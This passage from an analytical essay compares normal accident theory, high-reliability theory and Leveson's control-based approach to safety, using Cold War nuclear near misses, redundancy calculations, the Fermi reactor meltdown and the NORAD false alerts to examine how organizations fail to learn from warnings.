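Bourrier mainly replies that both critics and admirers have exaggerated what the Berkeley group claimed. Rochlin worried from the start that "high reliability" sounded like a fixed standard that an organization had met, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group reserved the term for organizations that society does not allow to fail. It never counted NASA as one, although many of Leveson's counterexamples come from the Space Shuttle. The group also did not set out to give advice, and Rochlin wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there". Hospitals and companies later turned its descriptions into instructions for achieving excellence.

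La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that the two theories compete and said the Berkeley research could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

This defence preserves the fieldwork but gives up much of the theory's challenge to Perrow. If the theory covers only organizations with well-understood technology and few competing goals, it does not show that anyone can run a complex, tightly coupled system safely. Diablo Canyon is the group's best evidence on that point because Perrow puts nuclear plants in his most dangerous category. Leveson and colleagues omit the plant from their list of the systems the group studied. But most nuclear plants have never had a meltdown, so one more safe plant is weak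 evidence.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic. In their view, both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory assume that accidents begin when something fails, and both pay too much attention to backups as the remedy. Backups can make a system more complex, as Perrow says, but engineers have other methods that make it simpler, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, separating parts that do not need to be connected, or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

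Some accidents happen even though every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that type of leg. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software would not have helped, because the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

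Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first write down the conditions that must always hold, for example that the power is never on while the door to a high-power source is open. They then map everyone and everything that is supposed to enforce those conditions, from legislators and regulators to managers, operators and software. Each controller needs an accurate model of what it controls, and feedback to keep that model up to date. The lander's software and the operators at Three Mile Island both had inaccurate models. The analysts also look for pressures that could weaken the controls over the years.

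This approach partly answers Perrow's argument that engineers cannot check every combination of failures. Dulac and colleagues note that a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. But somebody still has to think of the right conditions, and the designers of the Mars lander did not.

Much of the published support for the method comes from models. In an analysis of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to speed up development would make the design much less safe and, because of the extra rework, shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent. This finding is useful to a manager, but it isn't evidence that organizations using the method have fewer accidents.

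Leveson and colleagues disagree with Perrow less than it first appears. Both explain accidents by how the parts of a system are connected, and both recommend redesign, but they differ on whether redesign can always do enough. Perrow doubts it, while Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though somewhat less efficiently.

### Sagan's test

Sagan chose the US nuclear forces to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's because he needed a system that was clearly complex and tightly coupled, run by an organization that took safety seriously. He summarizes the reasoning in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A large arsenal and its command system are necessarily complex, and they are designed to be tightly coupled because the weapons must be ready for prompt retaliation.

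If high-reliability theory is right, backups, learning by trial and error, and strict discipline should keep such a system extremely safe. Perrow's theory, as Sagan extended it, predicts that all three will partly fail. Backups will create hidden ways for the system to fail. Leaders will blame junior staff for accidents, so junior staff will stop reporting them. A strong culture will lead people to protect the organization's reputation, if necessary by covering things up.

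Sagan considered the United States a tough test for the pessimists because its armed forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems there would probably be worse in other countries. The test was less severe in another respect. A nuclear force has to be ready to fight as well as safe, and the Berkeley group had worked mostly where conflicts between such goals were mild.

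No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, so Sagan could not compare the theories by counting disasters. Instead, he looked for near misses and examined how commanders responded. In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021), he said he had found the best known of them through declassified documents and Freedom of Information Act requests. Several of the near misses date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 22 October, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale on which 5 is normal and 1 means war.

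### The alarm at Volk Field

That day the US Air Defense Command began to move interceptors, the fighters that would shoot down Soviet bombers, away from their home bases so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, the command's official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, shows that some of the new bases were unprepared. Many had been equipped only to refuel aircraft and send them off again. The history calls the scattering of thirty or forty fully armed interceptors in the upper Midwest a security officer's nightmare. At a base in Arizona, a civilian contractor spilled 15 or 20 gallons of jet fuel while servicing an armed aircraft.

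One of these bases was Volk Field in Wisconsin. A squadron from Duluth, Minnesota, arrived there on 23 October, and aircraft from Michigan joined it two days later. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the Duluth command centre mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. This automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the region. Because of a wiring error, the one at Volk Field sounded the klaxon that signalled the interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at DEFCON 3, so they thought war had begun. An officer contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, and a car raced out to stop the aircraft, which were already starting down the runway. This version comes from a list of nuclear false alarms published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group.

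The list follows Sagan's book wherever accounts differ, so it is not independent confirmation, and most of the popular versions are not either. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, for example, refers readers to other popular articles. But some of the story has separate support. The official history confirms that the interceptors were at Volk Field and mentions that their nuclear-armed MB-1 rockets were difficult to keep warm enough. It also says that the command had to search for control tower operators to staff such bases around the clock, which may be why somebody had to drive onto the runway. Dan Barry, a pilot waiting on the tarmac that night, told a local newspaper in 2009 that he remembered "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles".

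Other details are less certain. In the Racket interview, Sagan says only that the pilots had started their engines. The bear is the most doubtful part. *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?* (Beach Combing, 2014), a post on a pseudonymous history blog, asks how investigators could have known that a bear had been on the fence. It also repeats, without a source, a rumour that the bear was really a serviceman returning late.

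Sagan's argument is the same whoever was on the fence, but what the aircraft could do matters. The danger was that a lone pilot who believed war had begun might fire a nuclear rocket at an airliner or at one of the many American bombers then in the air, not that the aircraft would bomb the Soviet Union. Sagan told Racket that it would still have taken "many steps" to get from such a shot to all-out nuclear war.

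### The missile test at Vandenberg

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten intercontinental missiles for test flights. At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, on a test scheduled before the crisis. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation gives the time as 4 a.m. on 26 October and says nobody had asked Washington for further orders.

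According to Sagan, no one responsible had considered how this might look from Moscow. If Soviet intelligence had learned that the base was arming its missiles, it could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack. His chapter and the foundation's list agree on the main events, although only the list gives the missile's type, a Titan. The danger is harder to establish, because the foundation assumes that the Soviets were watching American missile bases closely, and neither account describes any Soviet reaction.

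### The radar warning at Moorestown

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported by telephone that a missile from Cuba would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, alerted all its forces. Nothing exploded at 9:02, and the operators then reported their mistake.

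Two safeguards were missing that morning. Other radars that should have been able to confirm or contradict the warning were not operating, and the office that normally told Moorestown when satellites would pass had been given other work because of the crisis. In his briefer account, Sagan does not mention the satellite, but he too attributes the warning to a test tape and says NORAD discovered the error only when the explosion did not happen.

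Moorestown is the closest of the three to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The test tape, the satellite, the silent radars and the missing satellite information were each harmless on their own, but together they looked like an attack. At Volk Field, the main cause was one wiring mistake, although it mattered only because an alarm in Minnesota automatically set off others elsewhere. At Vandenberg, the same command made two decisions that were each reasonable, and the danger came from their combination, as with the Mars lander. Nothing failed there, so the case fits Leveson's account of accidents better than Perrow's, which starts from small failures.

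### Complexity, coupling and parochial interests

Sagan sums up the results in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, as three conditions that limit how safe a nuclear organization can be. The first is complexity, which often causes extra safety devices to produce hidden common-mode failures, where a single cause disables several safeguards. One of his main examples is a bomber that the Strategic Air Command kept flying over a radar base at Thule in Greenland to confirm any attack. If the bomber had crashed, the crash could have looked like an attack. The second condition is tight coupling, which means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. The third is parochial interests. People and units inside the organization have their own goals, which limit what it learns from accidents.

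Sagan's best example of parochial interests during the missile crisis is Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers there modified their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside help, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came afterward, somebody altered the evidence so that senior commanders would not find out. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes the breach as less deliberate. It says crews rushing to get the first missile ready had no armed guards to move the launch equipment and codes from their usual separate store, so they put everything in the silo together.

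If Sagan is right about the altered evidence, Malmstrom supports an incentive explanation more than a structural one, because someone was trying to avoid blame. Moorestown is better evidence for the structural explanation, because nobody there seems to have gained by taking a risk. So Sagan's evidence as a whole counts against high-reliability theory, but only part of it supports structure as a separate cause.

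### What near misses prove

Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow puts nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet in more than 60 years none had detonated by accident. Other industries don't fit Perrow's chart well either. Airliners rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow considers much less complex, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues add that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky everyone was or how well the safeguards worked.

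Officials have often credited the safeguards. When computer faults and a misplaced exercise tape produced false warnings of a Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. In a smaller incident in November 1962, an airman taking a short cut to work through a restricted area accidentally set off a new sabotage alert procedure, which the Air Defense Command's history describes as having worked "most efficiently".

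Waltz's more general reason for optimism is that every nuclear state has kept control of its weapons so far, including in the early years, when the weapons were crude and relations were at their worst. He adds that governments have every incentive to take care of their weapons, because an accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation. Sagan replies that a government's interest in safety does not guarantee it, because the government depends on large organizations with fixed routines and goals of their own.

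Sagan accepts the record and calls the superpowers' survival of the Cold War "a cause of celebration and wonder", which comes close to admitting that they did better than one would expect from his theory. But he compares it to walking across thin ice. The fact that two countries got across once does not show that the ice is safe for others or that the same two can keep walking on it.

A simple calculation partly supports him. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list supposes that each of 20 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster. If the incidents were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 98 percent. The good record is nearly as likely at the higher risk as at the lower, so it cannot show which is right. It does count against much larger risks, since at 1 in 10 the chance would be only 12 percent.

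The lack of accidental detonations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a detonation is only one possible kind of failure. It is some evidence about how well engineers designed the weapons and how carefully crews handled them, but much weaker evidence about whether a false warning could start a war, which was the danger at Moorestown.

The incidents differed in what prevented disaster. At Moorestown the planned technical checks were missing, and NORAD avoided a mistake because it took no irreversible step before the predicted time of impact. At Volk Field somebody checked with Duluth and somebody drove onto the runway. The accounts of Vandenberg describe no American safeguard coming into play. People did better than the equipment in these cases, which partly supports high-reliability theory, since the theory relies on people close to a problem to step in.

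*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by the London think tank Chatham House, also emphasizes human judgement. It lists 13 cases since 1962 in which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. The Taipei Times (2014) quotes its finding that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had several times prevented their use. An organization that is safe only when somebody breaks the rules is poorly designed for safety. Chatham House concluded from these cases that the risk was higher than people had thought.

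Local initiative can also make things worse. By Sagan's account, the officers at Malmstrom were acting on their own initiative too. Leveson and colleagues note that people can usually tell only afterwards whether a breach of the rules was life-saving or disastrous. Central command was not reliably better. During the crisis, the joint air defence command ordered pilots who were moving nuclear weapons between bases to fly with part of the ejection mechanism removed, so that they could not drop the weapon in an emergency. Air Force safety rules required the opposite. The air division responsible for much of the west coast objected and told its units to stop moving the weapons, but its superiors overruled it. According to the official history, the disagreement was still unresolved at the end of the year.

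Near misses are less worrying if the organization fixes what caused them. Sagan says the military did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Moorestown. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list has a partial counterexample. On 26 October a test missile launched from Florida briefly worried the operators at Moorestown, and commanders then ordered that radar stations be told of test launches in advance. The order dealt with real launches, though, and two days later the Moorestown operators raised the alarm over a simulated one.

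Nobody knows how many near misses there have been. In his work on how to study rare catastrophes, Bennett notes that the people involved have reasons to under-report close calls and occasionally to exaggerate them. Most of the known cases are American, and Soviet records are harder to get. More cases would not settle the argument by themselves, because each near miss can be counted as another success for the safeguards.

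The dispute has changed little since Sagan's book. In May 2026, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, included an event on the lessons of nuclear close calls. The news agency IPS (2026) reported from the event that "human intervention or sheer luck" had prevented nuclear war during the Cold War. Sagan and his critics disagree about how much of the avoidance of war was due to luck.

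The evidence from 1962 is strong enough to reject the optimistic claim that a disciplined, well-funded organization will keep a system like this almost free of serious danger, but it does not show that an accidental nuclear war was likely. Sagan's recommendation does not depend on how likely it was. He wants the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store parts of the weapons away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. A false alarm could then do much less harm, because nobody could launch within minutes. The drawback would be slower retaliation from a system the armed forces had built to be fast.

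## Redundancy and failures with a shared cause

Redundancy, the use of backups, is one of the conditions of safety in high-reliability theory, but Sagan blames it for some of the dangers in the American nuclear forces. How well backups work depends mostly on whether a single event can disable both the original and the backup.

### The arithmetic of backups

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. He was working with computers made of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, and suggested giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them produced. Downer (2009) traces the modern use of redundancy to this idea in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backups in aviation.

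Backups also let engineers claim a level of safety that they could never test directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that each safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. Engineers can't test a part for that long, but they can measure how often one part fails and multiply the probabilities to estimate how often the part and its backups would all fail.

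Suppose an alarm fails 1 time in 100. Two alarms are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Two independent alarms would both fail 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), and three would all fail 1 time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each alarm's failures come from something that disables every alarm at once, such as a power cut. If *p* is the chance that one alarm fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all *n* alarms fail is approximately

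*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

For two alarms this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 time in 925. A third alarm lowers this only to 1 in 999, and no number of alarms can get it below 1 in 1,000, because the power fails that often.

The second alarm is still worth having, since two alarms are about nine times safer than one. But an engineer who assumed that the alarms fail independently would overstate the safety of two alarms by a factor of about 11, and of three by about 1,000.

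### Where shared causes come from

A common-mode failure can have a cause that nobody has considered. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 that could fly on one engine lost all four over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud. Airlines had thought the loss of four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

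The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight in 1996 because its guidance computer shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer was identical and failed the same way within milliseconds, so a third identical computer would not have helped.

Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by making them different from one another. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. On one three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all the engines and left the oil-line seals out on each.

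Downer reports experiments in which backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than truly independent ones would have been. It is hard to know how much less, because measuring how often two very reliable parts fail together would require the same impossibly long tests that engineers hoped to avoid by multiplying the parts' separate failure rates.

Even so, airliners are generally about as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this to regulators making new designs closely resemble old ones whose records they know. Industries with newer technology have no such record, so they have to rely more on the multiplication.

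Extra parts can also add new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it is about 3.9 percent, because the extra engines almost rule out a total loss of power but double the number that can explode. Boeing used much the same argument, with very different numbers, to defend giving its 777 only two engines.

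### Three ways redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this tempting solution could make the facilities less secure, in three ways:

- Common-mode failure: every extra guard is another person who might be working for the terrorists, and one insider may be able to defeat the whole force.
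- Shirking: people take less care when they think that somebody else will do the checking.
- Overcompensation: people take greater risks because the system feels safer.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Somebody had apparently installed switches upside down, and more than 100 reviewers missed the mistake. The link to shirking is only a guess, since a smaller group might have missed it too.

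The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is better evidence for overcompensation. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets were unreliable, but each had a second ring behind it. According to Leveson and colleagues, the second ring helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed. The first ring's failure then led to the second's, so Challenger is also an example of common-mode failure.

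Shirking has to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second guard. Suppose a lone guard misses 1 intruder in 100. If two guards each miss a fraction *q* of intruders independently, both miss *q*² of them. The pair does worse than the lone guard only if *q*² is greater than 0.01, which means that each guard misses more than 1 intruder in 10, over ten times the lone guard's rate.

Mediocre guards leave less room for shirking. If a lone guard misses 1 intruder in 4, two guards do worse than one once each misses more than half, which is only twice the lone guard's rate. Shared causes also reduce the margin. If a tenth of the good guards' misses have a common cause, such as a broken floodlight, the pair does worse than one good guard alone once each misses more than about 1 intruder in 15.

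Shirking and overcompensation both involve incentives, so they are not purely structural. A guard who relies on a colleague saves effort, and a manager who uses up a safety margin gets a launch on time. Common-mode failure is the best candidate for a structural cause because it can happen even when everybody is careful.

### The bomber at Thule

Sagan's chapter on redundancy in *The Limits of Safety* is about the 1968 crash of a bomber that was watching the early-warning radar at Thule. If the Strategic Air Command lost contact with the base, it needed to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar or communications had failed. The flights began in secret in 1961, with nuclear-armed B-52s, according to doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*.

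On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of one of these bombers, where the crew had stowed cushions against a hot-air outlet. Six of the seven men aboard survived. The aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion, according to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*.

A crash on the base could have destroyed the bomber, the radar and the communications link together, even though the bomber was the link's backup and the two seemed independent. Commanders would have lost both sources of information at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion at the base would have made the false evidence of an attack even more convincing.

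The calculation for the alarms only covers alarms that fail to sound, so it leaves out this danger. Backups can also make false alarms more common. If two independent alarms each give a false warning 1 time in 100, at least one will do so about 1 time in 50. At Thule, the two sources were meant to be used to check each other, which would normally reduce false alarms, but a crash on the base would have made both give the same false warning.

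None of this happened in 1968, and only a crash in a particular place could have caused it. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, lists Thule among the accidents in which nuclear bombs did not detonate, though Sagan's concern here was a false warning rather than a detonation. Leveson attributes the lack of detonations to simple mechanical devices and three design principles (isolation, incompatibility and inoperability), but does not say how far the bombs at Thule already used them.

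### The Fermi reactor

Liquid sodium cooled the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It entered at the bottom, and a cone-shaped guide helped direct it up through the core. Late in the design, engineers covered the guide with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, if the core melted, the guide and plates were supposed to spread out the molten fuel so that it could not collect in one place and restart the chain reaction.

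Two of the plates tore loose, and the sodium carried them upward. According to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), a plate blocked about 97 percent of the flow to two fuel assemblies on 5 October 1966, and roughly 40 percent of one assembly and 25 percent of the other melted. Workers found the second loose plate only after draining the reactor two years later. In *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, Costello (1969) thought the second plate was more likely than the first to have blocked the coolant, because more of its surface was flat.

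Dulac and colleagues use the accident to illustrate Perrow's argument about redundancy. Workers removed the remaining plates and restarted the reactor several years later, although Dulac and colleagues say the accident disabled it permanently. By the time of the restart, engineers had concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow, the emergency they had added the plates for, could not happen.

The accident shows that a safety device can cause the harm it is supposed to limit, but it is a weak example of a normal accident because it was fairly foreseeable that a part could come loose and block a channel. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the designers could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate broke away.

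The operators also had warnings. In June, the sodium leaving some of the fuel was 20 to 25 percent hotter than elsewhere, and in August it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. They suspected faulty sensors, moved four fuel elements to test this, and started the reactor again. They could have found the blockage with reasonable effort, so ignorance was a large part of the cause.

### Do more guards make a plant less secure?

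In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, the Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect one another's work. He adds that a plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards or hire new ones without proper background checks. But he argues that these problems show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding guards makes a plant less secure overall.

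The answer depends on how quickly guards become less effective as their numbers grow. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with models in which each addition leaves the others with 85 or 95 percent of their previous effectiveness. If the guards otherwise act independently, the chance that at least one of them stops an attack is:

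| Number of guards | Sagan: lose 15 points | Bunn: keep 85 percent | Bunn: keep 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's model, two guards do better than one, but six are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. No public data show which curve relating the number of guards to security is right.

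A larger force may also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expects that they would be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. A larger force can also help against insiders. If three attackers arrive, one traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards but makes little difference in a force of twenty. With more guards, it is also possible to ensure that nobody does a critical job alone.

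Bunn suggests settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. The data would probably understate shirking, since the guards know when they are being tested.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of managers who keep hiring guards until a facility seems secure enough. The results supported two of them. With infiltration by insiders, the common-mode failure, security rose at first and then fell. Shirking wasted guards without making the policy backfire, but it worsened infiltration because managers hired even more people. Overcompensation also did not backfire by itself, but it left the system with little margin against infiltration.

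The results depend heavily on the numbers fed into the model. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that infiltration becomes 20 times as likely once the guard force is a fifth larger than managers can supervise, which makes a backfire hard to avoid. Another assumption was that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent, so enough hiring can always make up for shirking. The simulation is therefore better at identifying what would make a guard force backfire than at showing that real ones do. When the simulated managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, the backfire disappeared.

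### Safety without backups

Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. The methods they prefer, such as removing a hazard or loosening the connections between parts, can add safety without adding complexity.

If engineers give each of the two alarms its own power supply, and this cuts the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth, both alarms fail about 1 time in 5,050. If they instead add a third alarm to the old power supply, all three fail about 1 time in 999. Separate power supplies are extra parts too, but they remove a connection that the third alarm would leave in place.

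The remedy at both Fermi and Thule was to remove the hazard. Workers took out Fermi's zirconium plates, and the day after the Thule crash the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Nothing was lost by removing the plates, because the reactor had never needed them. Grounding the bombers meant giving up a force that would already have been in the air if the Soviet Union attacked first. Some hazards cannot be removed while the system exists. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown whatever the design, so a plant like Three Mile Island will always need a reliable way to cool it.

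## Why organizations fail to learn from warnings

An organization has to notice a hazard before it can remove it or build a defence against it. Near misses should make hazards easier to notice, but Sagan expected blame and cover-ups to keep organizations from learning from them. Other scholars have added causes that don't require bad faith: warnings can be ambiguous, they can get lost between departments, and people can get used to them.

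### False warnings at NORAD

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. One minute before he planned to call the president, he heard in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing, according to an account quoted by the National Security Archive. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

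NORAD was testing software on its warning computers, and data simulating an attack somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's staff had seen this danger and asked for a separate test computer, but did not get the money. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote in March that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault or to show whether a person or a computer had caused it. He still assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition".

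Less than eleven weeks later, the false warnings began again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Harold Brown to Carter, describes three in ten days. On 28 May a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June the screen showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD added a software check, but the check failed to catch the same error on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

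The cause was apparently a 46-cent computer chip. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages that looked exactly like attack warnings except that the number of missiles was zero. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

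NORAD did learn from these events. It sent up no fighters in June. Afterwards it changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of outgoing warnings. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with satellite and radar data before alerting the crews. NORAD also got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

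Broader changes came more slowly. GAO had complained since 1978 that too many offices were managing the computer programme and that the military's standard computers were inadequate for it. It later testified that nobody had acted effectively on its recommendations, and that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the November warning. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that in 1985 the system still used incompatible computers and false events had not stopped. But the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, found that the failures after 1980 did not put any forces on alert, so the military seems to have become better at handling false warnings than at preventing them.

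This is mixed evidence for Sagan's view that such organizations learn badly. The June fault had nothing to do with test data, so the safeguards added after November could not have stopped it. Hart and Goldwater disliked how four commands shared management of the system, but found no evidence that this contributed to the June alerts. The same chip did cause three false warnings, but they came within ten days, which left little time to learn from the first.

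### Blame and softened reports

In November 1979 the press, citing Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had caused a false alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, because the alarm came from a test run on a live computer. Sagan argues that officials blamed a tape, and later a cheap chip, because they did not want to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed. In 2019 UPI still called the event "a nearly catastrophic blunder".

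After an accident, organizations often write another procedure, or blame and retrain the person closest to it. The psychologist James Reason (1997) suggests that these responses are popular because people can see something happening, which relieves their anxiety, even though the responses may do nothing to prevent the next accident.

Blame sometimes reaches middle managers, as it did after Challenger, when NASA transferred some and others retired early. But after both Challenger and the NORAD false alarm, it did not reach the people who set the budget. NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer, and attributing the false alarm to a wrong tape draws attention away from whoever refused the request.

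Officials also softened what they told outsiders. Sources told The New York Times that the November warning had not been urgent enough to bother top officials, an account that concealed the calls to Brzezinski. The reassurance backfired when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter, worried most by the reports that American leaders had not known about the warning. The State Department then told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there had been no such alert.

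Brown promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with "a minimum of publicity". He is fairly honest in the memo, where he calls the situation very serious and admits that the fix of 3 June had not worked. Softening reports to the public harms learning less than softening reports to a commander, but it still does harm, because some of the strongest pressure for reform at NORAD came from Congress and its auditors. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines from ESReDA, covers both problems, listing under-reporting and unwelcome bad news among the symptoms of an organization that fails to learn.

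### Ambiguous feedback

Even an honest organization can have trouble deciding what an incident means. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the false alerts in June had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, and that in a real sense "the total system worked properly". But GAO, describing the same alerts, told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

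NORAD also had many signals to interpret. In 1979 it held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, on top of 3,703 routine ones. On 3 October 1979, an alarm reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, but the radar had picked up a falling rocket body. The officer who took the call about it found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). After so many false alarms, a State Department adviser worried about "complacency", and Brown worried that people might ignore a real attack.

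Sometimes the feedback is misleading because it is good. Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, describes an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed off California in 2000 after a large screw in its tail failed. The screw helped control whether the nose pointed up or down, and its nut would wear out without grease. Over the years, airlines, manufacturers and regulators agreed to lubricate it less and less often:

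| Date | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

No single step after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than 60 percent, but together the steps more than tripled it. Each step immediately saved a measurable amount of time and money. The screw kept working, and the loss of safety was harder to measure than the savings.

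Dekker doubts that a better reporting system would have helped. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, through a panel barely big enough for one hand, but they had no reason to report this because it was how they always did the job. David Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, is more hopeful, arguing that encouraging people to report more incidents will reduce the risk of disaster. The Alaska case does not settle the matter, because investigators found no sign that anyone had greased the screw properly at the last scheduled time. An ordinary maintenance failure may therefore explain as much of the crash as the longer interval does.

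### The O-rings

The best-known study of how people get used to warnings is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research soon after the accident and summarizes it in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024). She built on earlier work such as Barry Turner's on "failures of foresight", in which people overlook early signs of disaster.

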